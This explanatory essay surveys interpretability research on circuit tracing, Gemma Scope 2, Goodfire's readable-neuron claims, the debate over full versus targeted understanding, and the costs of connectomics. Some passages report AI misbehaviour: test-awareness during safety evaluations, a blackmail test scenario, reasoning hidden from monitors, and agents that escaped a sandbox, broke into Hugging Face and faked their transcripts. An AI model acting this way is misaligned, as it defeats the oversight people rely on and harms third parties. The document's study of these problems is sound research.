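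This makes it practical to intervene on every neuron. *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue, reports an experiment that pushed each of one model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and each time asked the model, "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. But calling the neurons involved "persona neurons" could repeat the mistake of labelling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor", because a large push can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with what the neuron normally does.

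Interpretability tools should in principle work on brains too. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, the main obstacle is that neuroscientists get much less information from their recordings than AI researchers get from models. Companies keep the parameters of most commercial models private, so outside researchers tend to study open models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

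Jonas and Kording's chip study showed that good access to a system isn't enough to understand it. Researchers still need a list of a model's parts and what each one does. Three recent attempts to make such a list differ mainly in which parts they start from.

### Circuit tracing

In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for showing how a language model produces its next word. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models.

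An SAE can show that an activation contains a feature for Texas, but not how the model computed it. The computation is hard to follow largely because thousands of neurons respond at once in the feed-forward part of each layer. A transcoder is a more readable substitute for that part. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transcoder has the same equations as an SAE but a different target. An SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder is trained to reproduce the feed-forward part's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation.

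Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the activations at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. With ordinary transcoders, a property that the model carries through ten layers might show up as ten separate features.

To trace a prompt, the researchers run the real model and save its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one. They then swap in the transcoders, hold the attention patterns fixed, and add corrections for the transcoders' errors. With these corrections, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.

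Once attention is fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. Each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has activation 3 and a weight of 2 onto a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature has activation 2 and a weight of 1, and the corrections add 1. The Texas feature then receives 6 + 2 + 1 = 9, two-thirds of it from Dallas. The attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow, and software removes the features that have little effect on the output. The corrections appear as "error nodes", which have no incoming arrows because the method can't trace their causes.

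In one example, the researchers gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. One went through the intermediate step of identifying the state: features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that make the model output "Austin". The other ran more directly from Dallas to Austin, consistent with a learned association between the two cities.

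The researchers then replaced the Texas features in the real model with features for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Their explanation had correctly predicted the result of a new intervention, which is the standard the pocket calculator illustrated. Good access to the model made this test possible. Shiu's simulation of antennal grooming suggested a similarly specific mechanism, but testing it would require silencing three particular neurons in a living fly.

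Circuit tracing can also reveal things that people couldn't learn by asking the model. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

These examples are successes, but the Anthropic team reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person took a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, partly because they had to work out what the features meant and group similar ones.

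The graphs also leave much of the computation unexplained. Without the corrections, the largest set of transcoders for a smaller test model chose the same next token as that model only about half the time. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the real model, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence without showing why the model attended to that word.

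Finally, each graph covers a single prompt. The transcoders come closer to a map of the whole model because they cover every layer and can process any text. But to learn how the model handles capitals in general, a researcher has to trace many prompts and look for what the graphs have in common.

### Gemma Scope 2

Few researchers could afford to train tools like these, so in December 2025 Google DeepMind released a free collection of them called Gemma Scope 2. The tools are for Gemma 3, a family of open models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

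The collection covers every layer of all five models. Each layer has transcoders, as well as SAEs for the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. The dictionaries come in several sizes, from about 16,000 features to about a million, and in most of them between 10 and 150 features are active at a time. Cross-layer transcoders, the kind that Anthropic used, are available only for the two smallest models because they take much more compute to train.

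According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, compared with two petabytes for the MICrONS images, and trained more than a trillion parameters. The five Gemma models have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the map has over twenty times as many parameters as the models it describes. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because many of the dictionaries are alternatives that nobody would use all at once. Still, it shows that a description of a model can be much larger than the model itself.

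To assess the quality of the reconstructions, McDougall and colleagues measured the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary failed to reproduce. They also measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text when they replaced its real activations with the reconstructed ones.

The two measures sometimes gave different results. The share of variation lost was roughly the same at all three places in a layer, but replacing the main stream harmed predictions more than replacing either of the other two. This is probably because all later layers depend on the main stream, while each of the other two outputs is only one addition to it. Reconstructions improved with larger dictionaries and with more active features.

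They also scored the features for interpretability, using a test much like the one that gave random networks good scores in Heap and colleagues' work. Features that were active less often scored slightly higher, and dictionary size made little difference. The team acknowledges that researchers have no agreed measure of a good SAE. They released some dictionaries in several versions with different random seeds, so others can check which features recur.

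The Gemma Scope 2 paper ends with a list of questions that its tools might help answer, such as how Gemma adds numbers, why attempts to get around a model's safety training succeed, and whether SAEs do better than simpler methods at practical tasks. It doesn't report a new explanation of anything Gemma does. Gemma Scope 2 resembles the BRAIN Initiative, which funded tools for other people to use. A researcher with a question about Gemma can now start work without training a dictionary first.

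### Lobes and small worlds

One question on the list is whether language models contain families of features that work together, as organs do in a body. Neuroscientists can study this kind of question with the tools of network neuroscience, which treat a brain as a set of points joined by lines and measure the overall pattern. A network is modular if its points form groups with many lines inside each group and few between groups. It is a "small world" if a point's neighbours are usually joined to one another, yet any two points are only a few steps apart.

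In 2024, Yuxiao Li and colleagues at MIT looked for large-scale structure in SAE features from the first Gemma Scope. They grouped features that tended to be active in the same stretches of text and found that features in the same group also had similar directions, far more than chance would predict. Features for mathematics and code, for example, clustered together in what the team called a "lobe", by analogy with the functional regions that brain scans show.

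The groups partly reflect the text itself, since a page of code has many code-related properties at once. The similar directions reflect something about the model, or at least about the SAE. But neither result shows that the lobe functions as a unit. To test that, researchers could remove the whole lobe and see whether the model gets worse at code but not at anything else. They would need to compare this with removing scattered features that are active just as often in code, because that might do the same damage.

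It is even harder to learn what a network does from a general statistic. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed that the worm's wiring diagram, the power grid of the western United States, and the network of film actors who have appeared together are all small worlds. If a language model's features also formed a small world, the model would share that property with a power grid as well as a brain, so the property wouldn't show what the model does.

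Such measures are more useful for deciding where to look. If features fall into groups that barely affect one another, researchers can study one group at a time, as *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposed for the fly. Researchers first need to compare the network with a suitably scrambled one, as with the simulated flies, because a few highly connected features can make all its paths short, however the rest is wired.

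### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both built their tools assuming that a model's own neurons are too muddled to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this assumption is mostly wrong.

A neuron is called polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated functions. In the most famous example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons. If this is right, which features share a neuron is almost arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study them.

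Cammarata helped propose this explanation in 2020, but he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, like the outline of a cat's pointed face or of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

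He calls the more general pattern recursive generalisation. As a network trains, a neuron that already detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might reasonably think it detected two unrelated things.

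The two theories make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, each neuron in a smaller network should represent more unrelated things. To test this, Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, and that he could interpret neurons at every size. He also reports that improving the network's design, without changing its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99 to 100 percent.

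This is his best evidence, because it compares networks that differ in a known way. But InceptionV1 only classifies images, and he was judging whether its neurons made sense to him. He told MIT Technology Review that he spotted the V shape in about five seconds, and someone that good at finding patterns could probably find something in common among many randomly chosen pictures. The V shape is convincing because it also predicts what the neuron ignores.

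### How Goodfire tested language models

Neurons in many current language models multiply two numbers together, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, call the gate and the up value:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the gate is 4, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 7.9, and an up value of −2 gives about −7.9. If the gate is −4, the activation is close to zero for either up value. A neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some texts (its positive pole), adding its output pattern to the main stream, and strongly negative on others (its negative pole), subtracting that pattern.

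In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and how many of a neuron's weaker activations one considers. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

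His tools also made the opposite mistake, making related activations look unrelated. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed to have nothing to do with ships, but the tool had examined only the preceding text, and the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Another neuron, in a larger model, responded to words containing "pr" and also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

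Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in November, along with an online atlas of neurons. They used a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so they didn't directly test the 90 percent estimate.

Deleting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each run increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent, so describing only a neuron's strong activations may be enough. But even if each neuron's description were short, an explanation of what the model did would still be long. If a model computes 400,000 neuron activations for a token, about 31,000 would be left, compared with 10 to 150 active features in a typical Gemma Scope 2 dictionary at one place in the model.

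Next, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and sorted its activations into "modes" according to these circuits. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

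- Another model used a description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The team switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that they could have undone.
- Using a description, they wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

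The first test is fairly easy. A vague description of the Colorado neuron, such as "American places", might also do well, because most random passages don't mention American places. Using passages about Utah and Wyoming would make the test harder. The second test is much more demanding, because the description has to predict the neuron's activity word by word and the guesses have to work inside the model. But it applies only to strong activations.

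Shone and Dunlap (2026) found some support for the idea in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to output "John" in two unrelated contexts. The neuron seems polysemantic because it is active for both the Gospel of John and the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

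They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because it allows a neuron to contribute unrelated concepts in different cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. That would make it easier to follow a concept through the model than many researchers had expected.

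### Why 90 percent can't be compared with 1.7 percent

News reports have compared the 90 percent estimate with a 2023 result from Cammarata's time at OpenAI, when his project could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. This difference does not mean that researchers now understand fifty times as much.

In 2023, a neuron passed only if GPT-4 could write a short explanation that accounted for more than half the variation in its activity. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons passed. The 2026 audit tested whether a pole, the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, had one main function. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to hundreds of other voyages could pass the new test and fail the old one. Counting poles separately also raises the number of successes, because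 a neuron with one function on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side counts as two.

The models differ too. For a closer comparison, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. This removes the difference between models, and a sample of 500 should be accurate to within about four percentage points. But he still used the looser standard, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent comes from better tools and how much from an easier test until someone scores the same neurons with today's tools and the 2023 rule.

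### The reception

An OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought Cammarata had defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and several of his examples still looked polysemantic. Even *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful essay about the result, says Cammarata may be right about his finding and wrong about what it means.

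Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and OpenAI has held talks with it about an acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want independent checks, which are possible because the Qwen models are open.

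If Cammarata is right, neurons have an advantage over dictionary features because everyone who studies a model finds the same neurons, whereas two SAEs trained with different random seeds may produce different features. But neurons exist only in the feed-forward layers, so an atlas of them leaves out attention, as Anthropic's graphs do.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a single, obvious function. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Checking for such combinations would be very difficult, because the 442,368 neurons in *Neuron Persona Library* form nearly 98 billion pairs, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons.

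Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which suggests that combinations matter in practice. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still make sense of the group. Neither Shone and Dunlap nor Goodfire have tested whether that also holds for something less clearly defined than a fact, such as an intention to deceive.

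## Complete understanding or targeted tools: the dispute among interpretability researchers

Nanda's doubts about readable neurons are part of a longer argument among interpretability researchers. Some want to understand everything that happens inside a model, while others want tools that answer particular safety questions soon, even if most of the model remains unexplained. In December 2026 the Anthropic team that had long pursued complete understanding announced that its priorities had shifted substantially towards such tools.

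### The original goal

Anthropic's researchers set out in 2021 to turn language models into "human-understandable computer programs" (*Transformer Circuits Thread*), much as programmers try to recover readable source code when they have only the machine instructions that a chip runs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the team's early reasons. People were still discovering abilities and problems in models years after training them. The team hoped that reverse engineering would help to find such problems systematically, and perhaps to anticipate them in future models.

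In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding how the brain works, so Anthropic could in principle meet this goal without fully understanding any model. But it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had detected most of a model's problems, because nobody knows how many there are.

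Even Chris Olah, a founder of the field who leads much of this work at Anthropic, has had doubts about whether complete understanding is possible. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he has said that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### Gao's case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he described as a personal view. He compares studying a model's behaviour to finding a bug by making a program print a few values as it runs. Each value reveals a little but can easily mislead the programmer. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who switch to one often discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks such access matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example,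 a model may behave well because it is honest or only to avoid being caught.

He also argues that understanding stays useful for longer than tricks do. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when a new kind of model makes it fail, whereas someone who fixes software by changing settings at random until it works has no idea when it will break again.

In his own work, Gao simplifies models before trying to explain them. In November 2025 he and his colleagues described small transformers trained with nearly all parameters fixed at zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. They then searched for the smallest set of parts that could do a task, such as closing quoted text in code with the same mark that opened it. In the circuit for that task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Attention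 then carries the type of mark to the place where the model has to close the quotation.

A well-known 2022 study examined how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit that outputs "Mary" involved more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens and have 64 channels each. The study did not try to explain the feed-forward layers. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

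His team also used a stricter test. To check that a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the model still does the task. If they average only over sentences about Mary and John, the averages will still contain the information that a name comes next, so the rest of the model still contributes to the answer. Gao's team averaged over all kinds of training text, which removes that information.

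Gao acknowledges that the comparison with 2022 isn't quite fair, because his team built new models to be readable while the earlier researchers studied GPT-2, an existing model. Parts chosen at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than the parts in the circuits his team isolated. He accepts that the method can't scale to the largest models by itself. He hopes instead for a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, whose recurring patterns would help researchers understand slightly larger models.

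Gao's approach is only one of several at OpenAI. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods the company currently invests in: fixed tests, monitoring of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. All three measure a model's behaviour, which can be done without knowing how the model produces it.

### Google DeepMind's simpler detectors

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little in the first half of 2024 because the team was improving its reconstruction scores without knowing whether SAEs were useful. So the team began testing them on practical tasks, and in March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues reported how well SAEs detected harmful intent in users' prompts.

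The rival was a linear probe, which is about the simplest detector possible. It multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights by training on labelled examples, here harmful and harmless prompts, and the probe flags a prompt if its score is above zero. The SAE detectors worked the same way but used the activations of a few dictionary features instead of the raw numbers. The team hoped that meaningful features would help the detector classify prompts unlike its training examples, since it would have fewer accidental patterns to learn.

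The opposite happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the reason seems to be that an SAE discards information when it rebuilds an activation. In the earlier example of a three-feature dictionary, a French text had the activation (4, 0) and a French text about food had (3, 1.7). The dictionary's "about food" feature was zero for both, but a probe could tell them apart by checking whether the second number is above 1.

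The team cut back its basic research on SAEs. Like Kenny Peng and colleagues, Nanda still thinks SAEs are good for discovering the unexpected, but not for detecting or changing a concept researchers already have in mind. The essay *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* similarly concludes that feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods at jobs such as lie detection.

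Nanda's favourite example of useful work came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model seemed to behave perfectly, but it had often realised that it was in a test. Researchers compared its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" with those on prompts like "you are talking to a real user". They subtracted the difference while the model ran, which seemed to stop it from believing it was in a test, so they could rerun the safety tests. Nanda noted that the ambitious methods had not helped with this problem.

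He now asks his team to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and find a task on today's models that stands in for it. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, as when the team recently read through records of Gemini 3's training to look for anything odd. But after about two weeks they look for a task that could show whether they have found something true and useful, and if they can't find one, they try something else.

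### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 3 December, Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the circuit-tracing papers, described a change of direction by Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). He wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

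One reason is that safety researchers may lose their easiest way of monitoring a model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, researchers will need to look at the activations.

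Another reason is that companies increasingly have real misbehaviour by models to investigate. Lindsey mentions attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to its decision.

Investigators of an AI incident may have little evidence to work with, as the best-known recent case shows. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. The agents had researched how to fake or delete their transcripts, and the investigators found small-scale tampering in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators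 could not query the main model involved, and Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in the 91-page report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

Better access might not have been enough. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's team as writing in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complicated settings. So the incident is good evidence that new tools are needed, but it doesn't show that anyone has them.

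Lindsey's team is continuing basic research on "model cognition" and on generalisation, meaning how what a model learns in training affects its behaviour in new situations. It also wants to describe models at several levels of detail. Anthropic lists one recent study that reported a kind of mental workspace in Claude, holding thoughts that don't appear in its output. Such a description could be useful without accounting for every feature, much as a biologist can study the fly's compass without modelling every ion channel.

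These reasons would all hold even if complete understanding were possible. Amodei's 2025 goal was also about detecting problems, so the team could still be pursuing it with a different method, though little time is left.

### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a new tool from Anthropic. The natural language autoencoder explains a model's activations in ordinary English instead of the list of features that a sparse autoencoder produces.

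The researchers start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. The researchers train both by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the estimate is close to the original.

Suppose an activation contains the information that the user is probably a nurse. If the verbaliser leaves this out, the reconstructor can't use it, and the rebuilt activation will be less accurate. Training therefore encourages descriptions that include the information. The tool has an advantage over a linear probe because nobody has to decide in advance to look for nurses.

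The team used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 refused on ethical grounds and wrote nothing about being in a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. The rate of test awareness measured this way was above 5 percent in ten of 16 evaluations, though the model almost never mentioned it in most of them.

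These readings could mislead because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth. The verbaliser isn't penalised for adding a false detail if the reconstructor ignores it. The two copies might also come to use some phrase as a private code that helps rebuild the activation but means something else to a human reader. Because the verbaliser is a language model, it can also write a fluent, plausible account even when it is wrong.

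Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. They also ran a test with a known answer, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than those with baseline methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. Their success is much better evidence than a plausible reading, since they could have been wrong. But the agents knew there was something to find, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

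The readings are also still a form of decoding, so they can suggest that Opus 4.6 represented the blackmail story as a test, but not that this is why it refused. To find out, researchers could remove the test awareness, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the model still refuses. They can't safely guess the result. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, even though one might expect them to behave best when they think someone is checking.

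### What each side might miss

Researchers can find out fairly quickly whether targeted work has succeeded, as neuroscientists could when they examined the retina's wiring to decide between explanations of how it detects motion. But researchers may check only for the problems they have thought of. A probe for harmful intent, for example, will not detect that a model has learned to flatter its users.

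Tools that can describe anything reduce this danger, but finding nothing with them is weak evidence of safety. Nanda wrote in 2025 that he was optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). He doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent AI, but he thinks that helping with the systems that come before it is reason enough to invest.

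Training a model against a detector creates a further problem. If the detector raises an alarm whenever the model represents a plan to deceive, and training penalises every alarm, the model could avoid the penalty by not deceiving anyone, or by representing the plan in a form that the detector can't read. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that this limits how much any targeted tool can achieve. If researchers understood the model well enough, they could find out what had gone wrong and correct the cause, and rely less on penalising a signal.

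That is the best argument for the ambitious programme, but it depends on knowing when the understanding is complete. People who map a fly's brain can at least check that they have assigned every fibre in their images to a cell. Gao admits that his field has no fully rigorous definition of full understanding. He proposes measuring progress with increasingly strict tests, including the kind that Goodfire later used, in which activations predicted from an explanation replace the real ones. He says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise.

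Gao finds this encouraging, because researchers who still have hard tests to pass can tell whether they are improving. It also means nobody can yet use a map to rule out hidden deception. Another commenter doubted that anyone ever will, since proving that no hidden structure undermines an explanation would require accounting for every detail of a model, which is more than a person can hold in mind. Weaker arguments might still be useful, but even those are hard to make in practice, partly because models can compensate for disabled parts. The commenter wondered why anyone would still call it "ambitious" to settle for less than a complete explanation.

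The choice of text matters too, because an explanation can pass every test on ordinary prompts and fail on an unusual one. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to predict behaviour that nobody has seen. Goodfire's optimism about readable neurons doesn't remove this difficulty. According to a post quoted in *I Can See Everything*, interpretability researchers, including Gao, were less enthusiastic about Goodfire's claims than many outsiders were.

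The two camps are closer in practice than their stated positions suggest. Gao thanks both Nanda and Lindsey for comments on his drafts, and even the commenter who thought full understanding was unattainable wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue. Much of the disagreement is about how long to wait for results. A defender of Gao's programme suggested calling a project promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Lindsey's team is looking for results within 18 months, so the two sides could agree on how well a method works today and still disagree about whether to fund it.

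## Whether mapping can keep pace with what is mapped

How long a complete map will take depends on how fast mapping improves and on whether the thing being mapped changes. A mouse brain will be the same size in 2040 as it is today, but language models have been growing, and companies replace them every few months.

### From the worm to the mouse

The first worm connectome took about a decade, but Jain and Lichtman note that scientists later made eight more in two years, or 40 times as fast per worm. The cost per neuron also fell, from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

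Most of the remaining human labour is proofreading. The FlyWire team spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its map of a female fly brain, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. The male fly map took 29 expert proofreaders three years and about 44 person-years of work, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, both teams spent about half an hour per neuron.

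Mouse neurons are larger than fly neurons and have more complicated branches. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading just the local part of one large cortical neuron's axon takes about 40 hours. By September 2024, the MICrONS Consortium had recorded 1,046,656 corrections to its map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At the usual rate of 400 to 600 corrections per person per week, making them all by hand would have taken about 40 years of full-time work, roughly the same as for a whole fly. Even after these corrections, fewer than 2 percent of the neurons had proofread axons.

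A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and roughly 500 times the volume of the MICrONS sample. In 2023 the British research charity Wellcome published a study of what mapping one would take. Its summary, *Scaling up connectomics*, estimates that proofreading the map with the technology of the time might take about 100,000 person-years.

| Map | Neurons | Person-years of proofreading | Hours per neuron |
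|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly brain | 139,255 | 33 | 0.5 |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 44 | 0.5 |
| Whole mouse brain (estimate) | 70 million | 100,000 | 3 |

The average of three hours is far below 40 partly because most mouse neurons are in the cerebellum, where the commonest type is tiny.

### The price of a mouse connectome

The table below breaks down the cost by stage. Most figures come from *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), which adapts them from the Wellcome study. The lower imaging figure and the number of microscopes come from Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*.

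| Stage | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 5 years with 20 electron microscopes |
| Aligning images and tracing cells by software | $800 million | 2 years |
| Storing the raw images in the cloud | Over $1 billion | |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

To estimate the imaging time, Zanichelli and colleagues divide 500 cubic millimetres of brain into cubes 10 nanometres wide, which gives 5 × 10¹⁷ cubes. One of the fastest electron microscopes, which scans with 91 beams at once, can image an average of about 200 million cubes a second, allowing for downtime. Twenty of them would therefore need 5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (20 × 200 million) seconds, or about four years.

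The storage estimate is less certain. At two bytes per cube, the images would fill an exabyte, which is a million terabytes. Cubes 25 nanometres wide would need only 64 petabytes. Researchers have compressed such images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. That much compression would reduce the exabyte to about eight petabytes.

Payne says that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the total. His figures support this only at the top of the range and without storage. At the bottom, with storage included, the share is about 77 percent. The range also depends a good deal on wages. Zanichelli and colleagues mention outsourced proofreaders at $10 an hour, and at that rate 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion. They also cite an estimate of "upwards of $1 billion" for the whole job, far below the $7 billion to $21 billion in the table.

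### Software and barcodes

Connectome researchers correct the errors that matter most until the map reaches a chosen level of completeness, rather than trying to correct every error. *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating this correction, calls it intractable to ensure that an entire reconstruction is correct.

Some errors break simple rules about what neurons look like. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes software that looks for signs such as an axon branch that doubles back sharply towards the cell body. The software treats this as a false merger and cuts off everything beyond that point.

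The largest reported gain comes from PATHFINDER, an AI system from researchers at Google and the Janelia Research Campus. It tries many ways of joining neuron fragments and checks whether each resulting shape is plausible. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, reports that the system made about a tenth as many errors in axons as the best earlier method in a sample of mouse cortex. By their calculation, proofreading could be up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain assumed.

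An 84-fold gain would cut 100,000 person-years to about 1,200, and $7–21 billion to roughly $80–250 million. The other stages would still cost about $2 billion, so the whole project would be only four to ten times cheaper. The gain may be smaller in practice, since 84 is the upper limit and the team tested the system on a small piece of one region.

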